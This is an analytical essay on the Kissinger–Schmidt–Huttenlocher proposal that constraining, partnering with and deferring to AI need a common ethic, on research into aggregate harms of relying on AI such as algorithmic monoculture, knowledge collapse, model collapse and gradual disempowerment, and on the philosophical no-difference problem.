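# Common ethical principles for constraining, partnering with and deferring to AI

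## Three ways of relating to an AI system, and the argument for a common ethic

People and organisations that use an artificial intelligence (AI) system must decide what it may do and how far to follow its output. A hospital decides whether a program may read breast scans alone or only alongside a radiologist. An air force decides whether a weapon may choose its own targets. In *AI and the Future*, the last chapter of *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher sorted such decisions into three kinds and argued that they call for a shared ethic. Kissinger had been US secretary of state, Schmidt had run Google, and Huttenlocher was dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

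They wrote that humanity can confine AI (they later say "constrain", meaning the same thing), partner with it or defer to it. Their example of deference is reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. If a program finds cancer earlier and more accurately than a human reader, using it saves lives. Partnership, they wrote, suits "self-driving vehicles that function as today's airplane autopilots do". Military uses need strict limits that everyone involved understands. They left open whether an AI copilot should defer to the human, or the human to the copilot, in an emergency in the air or on the road. They expected the answers to change as the systems improve and as people get better at testing them.

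The copilot question uses "defer" both for people giving way to machines and for machines giving way to people, which can be confusing. A machine gives way to a person because its designers built in a rule requiring it to, and that rule is a constraint on the machine, so it is clearer to use "defer" only for people.

### What the three words mean

Constraining an AI system means limiting in advance what it may decide or do, however competent it is. For example, a rule against a program launching a missile still applies if the program becomes better than the duty officer at reading radar, unless people decide to lift the rule.

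A person partners with an AI system when both contribute to a result and neither side's output is simply adopted. A person defers to the system when they accept its judgment in place of their own, in belief or in action. For example, a radiologist who privately doubts a program's reading but follows a hospital rule to act on it defers only in action.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a total evidence view, on which a user treats a reliable system's output as one reason among others and combines it with what she already knows. On the rival view, preemption, the output replaces her reasons altogether. The paper uses "deference" for the total evidence view too, but a user who weighs the output and could still reject it is contributing her own judgment, which is close to partnership. The difference between the two views shrinks as the output gains weight, and they lead to the same behaviour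 once nothing she knows could outweigh it.

Trust is an attitude that can be present or absent in any of the three relations. A translator may trust a program and still do the work herself, and a clerk whose employer insists on it may defer to a program he distrusts. Delegation means handing a task to the system, with or without later review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that in true delegation, authority, responsibility and accountability move with the task, which distinguishes it from handing a simple step to a subroutine. An editor who has a program draft a letter and then rewrites it has delegated without deferring, but if she sends the draft unread, she has also deferred to the program.

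It is harder to say what counts as mere tool use. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), argues that delegating to an agent is not tool use, because the decision affects quality, accountability and risk. That seems right for agents. A word processor is plainly a tool, since it settles no question that its user would otherwise have to judge. A pocket calculator is a borderline case, though probably not an important one. Its user accepts the result instead of doing the sum herself, but anyone can check the method.

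### Three cases

A driver using satellite navigation in an unfamiliar city chooses the destination, delegates the route to the device and defers to it at each turn. Near home, where she knows about the roadworks by the school, she considers the suggested route and follows only part of it, which is partnership. The device is the same in both cases, so constraint, partnership and deference describe how a system is used and cannot be identified from the product alone. The device's inability to steer is not a constraint, because a constraint limits something the system could otherwise do.

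The paper's own model of partnership is an autopilot supervised by a pilot. The pilot sets altitude and heading, the autopilot holds them, and the pilot watches the instruments and can take over. This is partnership only while the pilot is actually watching. If he stops, the aircraft flies exactly as before and the rulebook still lists him as supervisor, but he has deferred to the autopilot. A useful test is whether the result would have been different if the person had had good reason to object. By that test, the paper's remark about cars applies only to those with an attentive person on board, since passengers in a driverless car defer to it. Partnership can become deference without anyone deciding that it should. *HAIF* assumes that organisations under pressure to produce will steadily delegate more, so it requires teams to record each delegation and keep it reversible.

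The last case is a system that people defer to within fixed limits. Suppose a bank lets a program approve loans of up to 5,000 euros without review and sends larger ones to a loan officer. The bank has constrained the program and, within the limit, defers to it. Designers of AI agents build such arrangements deliberately. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists conditions that a person can attach to delegated authority: it may hold only in one region, lapse at a set time, or require several people to approve. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates two ways such an arrangement can go wrong. An agent violates its authority if it acts outside the set of behaviours its mandate allows. The paper measures a loss to the person who delegated only for behaviour inside that set. If the bank's program approved a loan of 20,000 euros, that would be a violation, which is a failure of constraint.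 A bad loan of 3,000 euros would be a loss, which is a case of misplaced deference, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

The "three primary options" can be combined. Constraint limits what a system may decide, while partnership and deference describe what people do with its decisions within those limits. Even the mammogram example combines them, since a program that reads scans may not also schedule surgery. Constraint excludes the other two only when the system may decide nothing.

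### The argument and its premises

The argument for a common ethic takes the authors five sentences. In steps, it runs:

1. A single decision to constrain, partner with or defer to an AI system may have no dramatic consequences.
2. In the aggregate, the consequences of such decisions are magnified.
3. People cannot make these decisions in isolation.
4. If humanity is to shape the future, it needs to agree on common principles to guide each choice. Without a common ethic, separate actions will only magnify instability.

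Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. The first is hard to deny, since it is only that a decision "may or may not" matter much. The argument relies mostly on the second, which as worded is too weak to support premise 3, because good effects can be "magnified" as well as bad ones. If ten thousand hospitals each adopt a program that beats their own radiologists, they save a great many lives without consulting one another. Premise 3 follows only if the combined choices cause some harm that nobody can see in any one of them, such as every hospital missing the same tumours because all of them bought the same program. The chapter offers little evidence on whether such harms occur.

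Premise 3 cannot be literally true, because people make such decisions in isolation every day. It could be a factual claim that the results of one party's choice depend on what others choose, or a moral claim that each party ought to consider the others. The chapter gives most support to the factual reading. It warns that advantages may go to whoever moves first, and that competition could force systems into use before anyone has assessed the risks. It also asks whether leaders whose opponent has deployed AI could responsibly decline to deploy their own. These points concern armies and rival firms. A clinic choosing software for its scans faces much less of this pressure, so the premise looks stronger in some fields than in others.

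Premise 4 mixes the two sorts of claim. That humanity ought to shape its future rather than merely undergo it is a moral commitment, which the authors state as a condition with "if". That separate actions will magnify instability is a forecast. The closest thing to evidence for it in the chapter is a comparison with the statesmen of 1914, who did not see how the old logic of mobilisation, combined with new technology, would pull Europe into war. One analogy is not enough to justify a word as strong as "only". The authors also don't argue that shared principles are the best remedy. Even if separate choices do add up to harm, a treaty, a regulator or a technical fix might deal with it better. The authors concede that collective action will at times be impossible, which doesn't refute the need for it but does mean that people will have to make some choices well without any agreement to guide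 them.

### What an ethic is, and whether the book supplies one

A common ethic consists of principles that many independent actors accept and expect one another to follow, whether or not law enforces them. States make laws and enforce them within their territory. A policy is a course of action that one government or organisation sets for itself and can change alone. A technical standard specifies, in terms an engineer can test, how a product or process must meet a requirement.

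The chapter's demand that AI take no irrevocable action without human supervision, monitoring or direct control shows how an ethic differs from a law, a policy or a standard. If the demand were an ethic, commanders in rival states would each hold to it and count on the others to do the same. A parliament could make it a law, and a single defence ministry could adopt it as policy and drop it the next year. A standard could set how many seconds an operator has to cancel a strike, but it could not settle whether the machine should be allowed to strike at all.

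Reviewers looked for such principles and were mostly disappointed. Mills, in *'The Age of AI and Our Human Future' Review*, written for the Wall Street Journal, found more questions than answers. Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, quoted the call for governments, universities and companies to establish limits and asked only, "How?" Huminski (2021), in the Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, was kinder and thought the shortage of answers useful because it makes readers do the work, though he passed on the Financial Times's worry that three such experts had so few. The book may not have been meant to offer more, since a review for The Gospel Coalition, a Christian website, gives its stated aim as equipping readers with "a template" for deciding.

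The complaint is a little too sweeping. Besides the rule on irrevocable actions, the chapter says that people should be able to check and correct what AI systems do, and that designers should explain their systems to non-technologists. It also calls for outside review and some form of human appeal where an algorithm polices online speech. But these principles are nearly all about limits and oversight, and none covers when a hospital may defer to an AI system. The examples suggest, roughly, that people should defer to a machine where it is measurably better and constrain it where it can kill. The chapter never states this rule, and its two halves conflict when a weapon is measurably better than a soldier.

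Kissinger more or less granted the point. When the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) asked how to begin, Kissinger proposed a national group of leading figures, studies by AI companies of what their discoveries imply, and a dialogue between countries. He added that he "did not know the outlines of an answer" when the three began. Schmidt was more definite that humans must keep control of systems that could automatically start a war on a warning of attack.

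Rotenberg (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, raised a different objection, that the book leans towards deference. On his reading, it asks people to accept it when an AI denies them credit or a job interview without explanation. The last chapter does not support this reading very well, since it says that deference would erode human reason and calls the urge to treat AI's pronouncements as quasi-divine "misguided". Rotenberg's other point, that common principles already existed on paper, is harder to answer. The OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set in 2019, the G20 countries, including Russia and China, backed similar guidelines that year, and UNESCO endorsed a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. If humanity needed agreed principles, there has to be some explanation of why these did not meet that need.

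### What the authors added later

In a 2021 essay for the Wall Street Journal, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, the three described both deferring to AI and resisting it as extreme reactions. They wanted a middle course that shapes AI with human values, such as dignity and moral agency, and a US commission to think it through. This seems to conflict with the book, which recommends deference for mammograms. The two are consistent only if the essay means deference as a general habit. A later essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, comes closer to the sorting problem by asking which questions people must reserve for human thought and which they may risk on automated systems, but it does not list them.

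*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) makes dignity central. Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, finished the book after Kissinger's death. They wanted an attribute that most people could support as a minimum standard for what they build, without limiting what more they could do, and chose dignity partly because international agreements and world religions already use it. The passage on defining humanity ascribes dignity to creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal but can freely choose what they conceive as good over what they conceive as evil. An AI system probably does not qualify, and the book compares it to Hamlet, a combination of words that cannot make a new choice.

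They acknowledge that their definition may leave out a person who is conscious but unresponsive, so they suggest that dignity, once gained, should not be lost. They also anticipate the objection that the idea is vague enough to please everyone, and they admit that "dignity alone cannot be enough". Dignity does offer some guidance on the three relations. If freedom is part of the human ideal, people should keep making conscious choices, which counts against habitually deferring to AI, though this does not help a radiologist with a particular scan.

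*Genesis* limits the common ethic to a shared baseline. As quoted in The Washington Times (2024), it holds that no culture should expect to dictate the morality of AI to another, so machines would learn different rules in each country "within baseline constraints". Coleman's review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, notes that it recognises how hard consensus will be. A year after the book appeared, Schmidt's TIME essay, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, still expressed hope that people would find new ways to remain in command of AI, "be they technical, institutional, or ethical".

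## How separate choices to rely on AI add up

Researchers have proposed at least four ways in which individually sensible choices to rely on AI could add up to harm. Decision-makers who use the same systems may make the same mistakes. People who take advice from AI may stop adding to shared knowledge. AI models may deteriorate as developers train them on the output of earlier models, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them.

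How much this matters depends on how often people defer to AI, which is uncertain. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" in a narrow sense that amounts to deference, where someone adopts an AI system's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or comparison. They point out that most studies of people consulting AI about health, law or money record what people say they do or would be willing to do, and few observe their decisions. For example, people commonly ask chatbots about rashes, but nobody knows how many then skip the doctor because of the answer.

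### Mistakes that coincide

Suppose three employers screen job applicants, and each screen rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the screens err independently, the chance that all three reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the employers all buy the same screen, the chance is 20 percent. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, 8 would be rejected by all three employers in the first case and 200 in the second.

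Each employer wrongly turns away 200 people either way, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records. They might even have good reason to switch to the shared screen. If it errs only 10 percent of the time, each employer halves its mistakes, but the number of qualified people rejected by every employer rises from 8 to 100. The argument for a common ethic depends on harms like this, which are invisible in any single choice.

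When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar AI systems, their errors coincide. This problem is usually called algorithmic monoculture, a term that comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Human recruiters' errors were never fully independent either, because recruiters also share prejudices and look for the same things on a CV.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, treated the harm to applicants who are shut out as a separate concern and asked whether sharing an algorithm can leave employers worse off. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate than the evaluators and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked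 candidate still available. Under two conditions, there is a level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

One condition is that a second, independent ranking is useful. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either must be better, on average, than the runner-up in the same ranking. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm chose less accurately, because good candidates are then more likely to remain.

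The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one firm uses it, the other would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If the first firm went back to an evaluator, it would overlook the best candidate more often and leave her for the second, which would then do better. So both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still gain by giving it up together. Economists call this pattern Braess's paradox, after the finding that a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

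The losses in their worked examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4 percent less than if both firms had used evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain drops from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears once the algorithm is far more accurate than the evaluators, and it never arises under one standard model of ranking errors.

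Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each choose their source of advice selfishly still achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources there are. They call this "rather reassuring", though the guarantee still permits the loss of half the value in the worst case. It assumes, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A screening tool that consistently underrates good applicants from one group breaks that assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

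Measurements of language models suggest that employers who buy from different vendors escape only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was higher between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The second finding is more worrying, because employers who each look for the best model will tend to end up with models that fail on the same cases.

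*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a particularly strong overlap in models' errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. If 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time but erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

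Part of this overlap comes from the questions, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. Colombian lawyers who studied from the same textbooks might choose them too, and those lawyers are the relevant comparison if the models are to replace them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for tempting wrong answers by comparing how often each pair of models agrees with how often the other models' wrong answers predict they would. This isolates the overlap specific to that pair, but it also removes the mistakes that all the models share, which matter most for monoculture.

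Coinciding errors probably do the most damage when conditions change and a method stops working for everyone at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale on lenders whose converging methods of assessing credit failed together when the economy worsened. That case doesn't depend on modern AI, which suggests that the danger comes from convergence and that AI is one possible cause of it.

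### Knowledge that nobody replaces

People who take advice from AI may also deplete a resource they share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models how this could happen.

A doctor needs both general medical knowledge and facts about her patient. Working through a difficult case teaches her about the patient and also a little about medicine, which eventually reaches her colleagues. She does all the work but considers only the benefit to her own case. If an AI system gives her good advice about the patient, she gains less from working the case out, so she does less of it. Her decision today is no worse, and probably better. But later doctors inherit less general knowledge, and without it, effort on a single case achieves less, so they make less effort too.

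The mathematics follows the stock of general knowledge from one period to the next. Let X be the stock, measured by how precisely the community knows a set of facts that keep changing. Let E be everyone's total effort, c the public knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and s the speed at which the facts change. The stock in the next period, X′, is given by:

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + s

Effort increases the stock and change reduces it. AI does not appear in the equation because, in the basic version of the model, it affects general knowledge only by reducing E.

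The long-run outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. If a 1 percent fall in the return reduces effort by more than 4 percent, general knowledge can fall to zero. In that case, as long as AI's accuracy stays below a certain level, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with little eventually loses it all. If AI's accuracy rises above that level, every community loses its general knowledge, regardless of how much it had at the start.

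If effort responds less sharply, the trap disappears, but more accurate AI still leaves a smaller stock of general knowledge. Welfare may rise at first as AI improves, but past some point it falls, because each improvement in already good advice adds less than the one before, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. This milder result matters more to the argument about a common ethic because it does not require people to give up effort so drastically. The model does not establish whether real systems will ever be accurate enough for welfare to start falling.

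The pessimism depends on some strong assumptions. One is that advice about a particular case is worth nothing to a person without general knowledge. This is doubtful, since a driver who cannot read a map can still arrive by following the navigation system. Another, in the basic version, is that AI supplies no general knowledge of its own. The paper drops this assumption in an extension where AI generates new data. It reports that the main results still hold unless such data can fully replace human effort, although a collapsed community keeps some general knowledge in this extension.

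Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that AI can itself add to shared knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as a system that has plainly added to what biologists know. They also note that AI could make it easier to turn a private solution into a public write-up, so less effort might still produce more shared knowledge. The extension only partly answers the objection about new data, because it does not settle how much such systems contribute in practice.

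Their best criticism is that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort. Doctors and engineers keep learning because licences, liability and reputation require it, so the size of the cut probably varies a lot between fields. They add that critics since Socrates have predicted that each new tool for thought would ruin the mind, and have mostly been wrong. That history is a weak reason for doubt here, since they concede that AI replaces the reasoning itself, while writing and print only stored or spread its results. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each cohort of people all at once with an identical one, so no older generation overlaps with a younger one to teach it. She argues that adding older people who teach younger ones would change the results on stability.

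Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable platforms and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. This fits the model well, but the programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company documents, in which case some of the knowledge still exists where outsiders cannot see it. They may also have spent the time saved on harder problems. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline in reading and writing on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Neither finding shows that programmers or readers as a group know less than they did.

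The model implies a drastic remedy. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would suspend agentic AI until public knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. No company would degrade its own product alone, so the remedy would require collective action.

### Models that learn from their own output

Language models learn from text, and a growing share of text now comes from language models. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, the rarer parts of the original human material disappear and quality can decline, which researchers call model collapse. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) treat model collapse as a social dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen otherwise.

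In the "collaboration game", people pair up to produce something together. Each can do the work by hand, have AI do it, or do nothing, and both share whatever the pair produces. Working by hand takes more effort than using AI. People copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread. AI work starts out as good as human work but gets worse as more people use AI.

Two parameters determine the outcome. One is the strength of the incentive. People would do the task without AI only if the incentive is strong enough that their own share of the benefit exceeds the cost of doing it by hand. The other is the severity of model collapse, or how fast the quality of AI work falls as use spreads. The values Baumann and colleagues use in their illustrations give the following average payoffs before and after AI arrives.

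| | Mild collapse | Severe collapse |
|---|---|---|
| People would do the task anyway | Everyone uses AI; 2.5 rises to 2.6 | Half use AI; 2.5 falls to 2.25 |
| Nobody would do the task without AI | Everyone uses AI; 0 rises to 1.6 | A quarter use AI and the rest do nothing; 0 rises to 0.375 |

The loss occurs when people value the task and collapse is severe. The first person to use AI then earns 3 instead of 2.5, because the quality is still high and the cost is lower. Others follow until half the population uses AI, at which point AI work has become so much worse that the saving no longer makes up for it. Everyone then earns 2.25, including those who still work by hand.

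The paper proves that this loss always occurs when human work and AI work persist side by side. People who still work by hand put in the same effort as before, but some of their partners now contribute worse work, so they benefit less. AI users must benefit equally, or people would keep switching. A stable mixture of human and AI work therefore means that everyone is worse off, even though it looks like healthy coexistence. Even mild collapse reduces welfare if everyone switches to AI and quality falls by more than the effort saved.

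Baumann and colleagues suggest poetry, journalism and scientific writing as tasks where AI use does harm, and automated transcription as one where it doesn't. But people who use AI for transcripts all day may, out of habit, also use it when they write, which would spread its use to the harmful tasks. A regulator who examined each task separately would miss this effect.

The game's weak point is its assumption that quality must fall as use spreads. It leaves out developers, who can keep their old training data, filter out AI-written text, pay people for fresh material, or keep selling last year's model if the new one is worse. An older model does go out of date as the world changes, but this decline is slower and milder than the one in the game. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent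 of US news articles, and also describes significant improvements in models' reasoning. So AI text has spread without any visible collapse so far. Baumann and colleagues answer that early effects may be subtle and compound over time, which is possible but hard to test.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that even if a company trains only on text that people wrote, those people may have taken their opinions and phrases from AI. Researchers have found vocabulary associated with language models in podcasts as well as in academic papers. This is evidence that AI has influenced how people speak, but it is far from showing that people's decisions have changed.

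### Ideas that converge

The loss of variety is easier to observe than the loss of quality. In an experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser let some short-story writers use ideas from a language model. The assisted stories were individually more creative, but they resembled one another more than the unassisted ones. The experiment tested one short task with models that are now old, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite other controlled studies with the same pattern. None of these studies followed what happens when the more uniform output becomes training data for the next model, so they do not confirm the feedback loop.

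In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which solutions to climate change AI models suggest less often after developers train them to be helpful and safe. Earlier research had identified this training as the main cause of uniform answers. They asked 29 models for solutions, in 64 wordings and 50 times per wording, and compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had received the further training. They found that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of perspectives. Most of the models they used were small or inexpensive, so the exact pattern may not hold for the best ones.

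A study of 27 models found that their answers contained a narrower set of claims than a basic web search. Together with the research on shared mistakes, this makes it less likely that competition between AI companies will preserve variety by itself. Uniformity does no harm when the shared answer is true. A thousand students who ask how vaccines work should get much the same explanation. Losing variety matters when a question has many reasonable answers, or when the best answer is one that few people have thought of.

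### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over its own institutions without any sudden seizure of power by AI. This is the largest claim about aggregate effects and the hardest to test. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because firms could not function without workers and customers, or governments without taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over enough of these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, since a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does.

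The effects could reinforce one another. A company that employs hardly anyone can still lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that gets its revenue from such companies has less need to please voters. States funded by oil are a partial comparison, because rulers who do not depend on taxing their citizens often give them less say in how they are governed.

But people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political weight in most democracies because they vote and the law protects their property. Citizens might keep their influence in the same way if AI took over most jobs. The objection is that pensioners live in societies that other people still run, so their rights have always been backed by somebody's labour. That seems fair, but it leaves both sides without a close historical precedent.

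Another objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. If AI systems reliably do what their users ask, a citizen could have one watch her government and warn her when it ignores her. This would help only if she could act on the warning and the government did not have much better systems. The objection does show that the argument depends on who controls AI as well as on how much AI there is.

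People can also easily confuse a loss of influence by humanity with a transfer of influence between people. Peter and colleagues warn that if a few language models become the main channel for knowledge, the power to decide which topics get attention will pass to the companies that own them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make a similar point about values, which users may absorb from a system without noticing that its developers chose them. In both cases some humans gain power over others. This is a serious but older problem, and governments already have some tools for it in competition law and media regulation.

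### Where aggregation helps or cancels out

The evidence for these mechanisms is very uneven. Researchers have measured the overlap in AI models' mistakes, the decline of questions on Stack Overflow and the similarity of AI-assisted stories, but each of these is only one step in a longer causal chain. The final loss of welfare, whether from shared hiring algorithms, lost knowledge or model collapse, has so far been shown only in theoretical models. Gradual disempowerment is a conjecture, and no one has measured even a first step that would distinguish it from ordinary automation. The harm to the shut-out applicant is better supported than any of these, because employers that share a screening tool and its mistakes will necessarily reject the same people wrongly.

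In the same models, separate choices sometimes do no harm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring market, when the algorithm is only slightly better than the human evaluators, one firm may use it while the other keeps its evaluator. Each firm gains from being different, so self-interest preserves some variety without a shared principle. In the collaboration game, AI always raises welfare on worthwhile tasks that nobody would otherwise do, even when collapse is severe.

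Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling human knowledge more widely always increases welfare and makes collapse less likely, although the accuracy of AI that a community can withstand without collapse grows only with the logarithm of its size. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare AI systems that each combine the beliefs of one community or field with a single system that combines everyone's. They find that the local systems improve learning in every environment considered, and that replacing them with the single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

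A shared system also has an advantage that the models leave out. If three employers use the same faulty screening tool and someone discovers the fault, the vendor can correct it for all three at once, whereas each employer's own prejudices would have to be corrected separately. This only helps if someone looks for the fault across employers, which no single employer has much reason to do.

Finally, the effects of relying on AI have to be compared with what people would have had without it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that AI advice can reach people who could never afford a lawyer and show them options they would not have considered. A thousand tenants who receive the same decent but imperfect advice about an eviction may make the same mistake, but if they would otherwise have had no advice, most of them are probably still better off.

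## Whether systemic effects call for a common ethic

Even if some of these combined harms are real, it does not yet follow that any particular employer, doctor or student should rely on AI less. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help instead of posting on a public forum can agree that public knowledge suffers when millions of people do the same. She can also point out that her one question makes no difference to the forum. If every user of AI can truthfully say this, a common ethic seems to require nothing of anyone.

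Philosophers call this the no-difference problem, and they have argued about it for decades, mostly with examples about pollution, meat and voting.

### The person who makes no difference

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described five mistakes people make when they work out what one person contributes to a joint result. One is to credit each person with an equal share. Suppose rising water threatens a hundred miners, any four people standing on a platform can lift them out, and four people are already going. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. By equal shares, joining would count as saving twenty lives, which is more than ten, but the four would save the miners without help and the ten others would die. For the same reason, an employer cannot work out its responsibility for the applicants whom every employer rejects by dividing the number of those applicants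 by the number of employers.

Another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman's shot changed whether he died, yet both did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

The other mistakes are to ignore very small chances, very small effects and imperceptible effects when a great many people are involved. Parfit's example of a small chance is a vote with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With two hundred million Americans, voting is still worthwhile if the better candidate's average benefit to each American would be more than half the burden of voting. His example of an imperceptible effect is a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a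 thousand men in a desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice, but together the pints relieve the men's terrible thirst.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, doubted that such reasoning binds individuals. He surveyed the moral principles that might require a person to cut her greenhouse gas emissions and found none that he could defend. His best-known example is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun. He accepted that staying at home would be morally better but denied that anyone is obliged to do so. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the same view against several objections, including that such a drive can be expected to do more harm than good.

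That objection draws heavily on *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011), which argues that many of these cases contain hidden thresholds. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 ignores most individual sales, but every 25th sale makes him order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many other people will buy chicken that day therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it.

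Suppose an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a harm of size 1,000. The probability and the size cancel out, so the expected harm is 1. If the act also benefits the person doing it by 0.4, she should expect to do 0.6 more harm than good, even though the act triggers no harm 999 times out of 1,000.

This argument works only if the chance matches the size of the harm. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so a small change in demand may never reach the farm. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to 0.1 and the benefit of 0.4 outweighs it. Kagan accepts one exception. A customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chicken today, and that orders rise only at multiples of 25, does no harm by buying the 67th.

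But most customers do not know how close their purchase is to a step at which farms change production. If farms raise 1,000 fewer chickens when 1,000 fewer people buy one, the average effect per customer over that range is one chicken, however the steps are spaced. A customer can expect to do less harm than average only if she has reason to think she is far from a step.

Some harms may build up without any single contribution making a perceptible difference. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase the current through every victim by an amount too small to feel. Kagan argued that such a case is impossible. A victim asked whether he is in pain says no when there is no current. If no single increase changed how he felt, he would keep saying no, even at full current, when he is in agony. So at least one increase must be perceptible.

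In a reply published the same year, Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no exact point at which things change. An overfished lake, for example, may have no precise number of fish below which the population stops recovering. The phrase "stops recovering" does seem vague, but the objection is less convincing when applied to the number of fish, since taking more of them must at some point change how many there are next year. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky exposed serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false.

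In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky also criticises Parfit's appeal to sets of acts. If a torturer's turn of the dial makes no difference to the pain, it is unclear why the turn belongs to the set of acts that causes the pain. Parfit (1988) had already given up this appeal in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that people never need to consider what they do together, as long as they weigh the expected effects of what each of them does.

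Nefsky's own view is that an act can help to bring about a result without deciding it, and she insists that people need this kind of practical reason to act. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) considers the reply that a person should pour in her pint to show solidarity with the thirsty men. But she could show it just as well by holding up a banner and keeping her water. A common ethic for AI must also provide a practical reason for what it requires. A programmer who is expected to post her solutions in public should be able to learn from it whom this might help.

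### Which users of AI make a difference

In hiring, one employer acting alone can make a surprisingly large difference. Suppose that fifty employers use the same screen, which wrongly rejects the same 200 out of every 1,000 qualified applicants. If one employer goes back to its own method, which also wrongly rejects 20 percent but makes independent mistakes, it will consider 160 of those 200 people. The other 40 will still be rejected by all fifty employers. Each later employer that drops the shared screen will make a smaller difference than the one before.

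Shared knowledge works more like the water cart. Suppose that a programmer's public answer would save 2,000 later readers three minutes each. Each reader would lose little without it, but together they would save 100 hours, probably far more time than she spent writing it. Many answers help nobody, and she cannot tell in advance which ones will help. She therefore has a reason to post some answers, but hardly a strict duty to post them all.

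The excuse is most plausible when people worry that their AI-written text will spoil the training of future models. One person's emails are a negligible part of what developers collect. There might be a threshold beyond which models get noticeably worse, but nobody knows where it is or how close the next email would bring us to it, so there are no reliable numbers for Kagan's multiplication.

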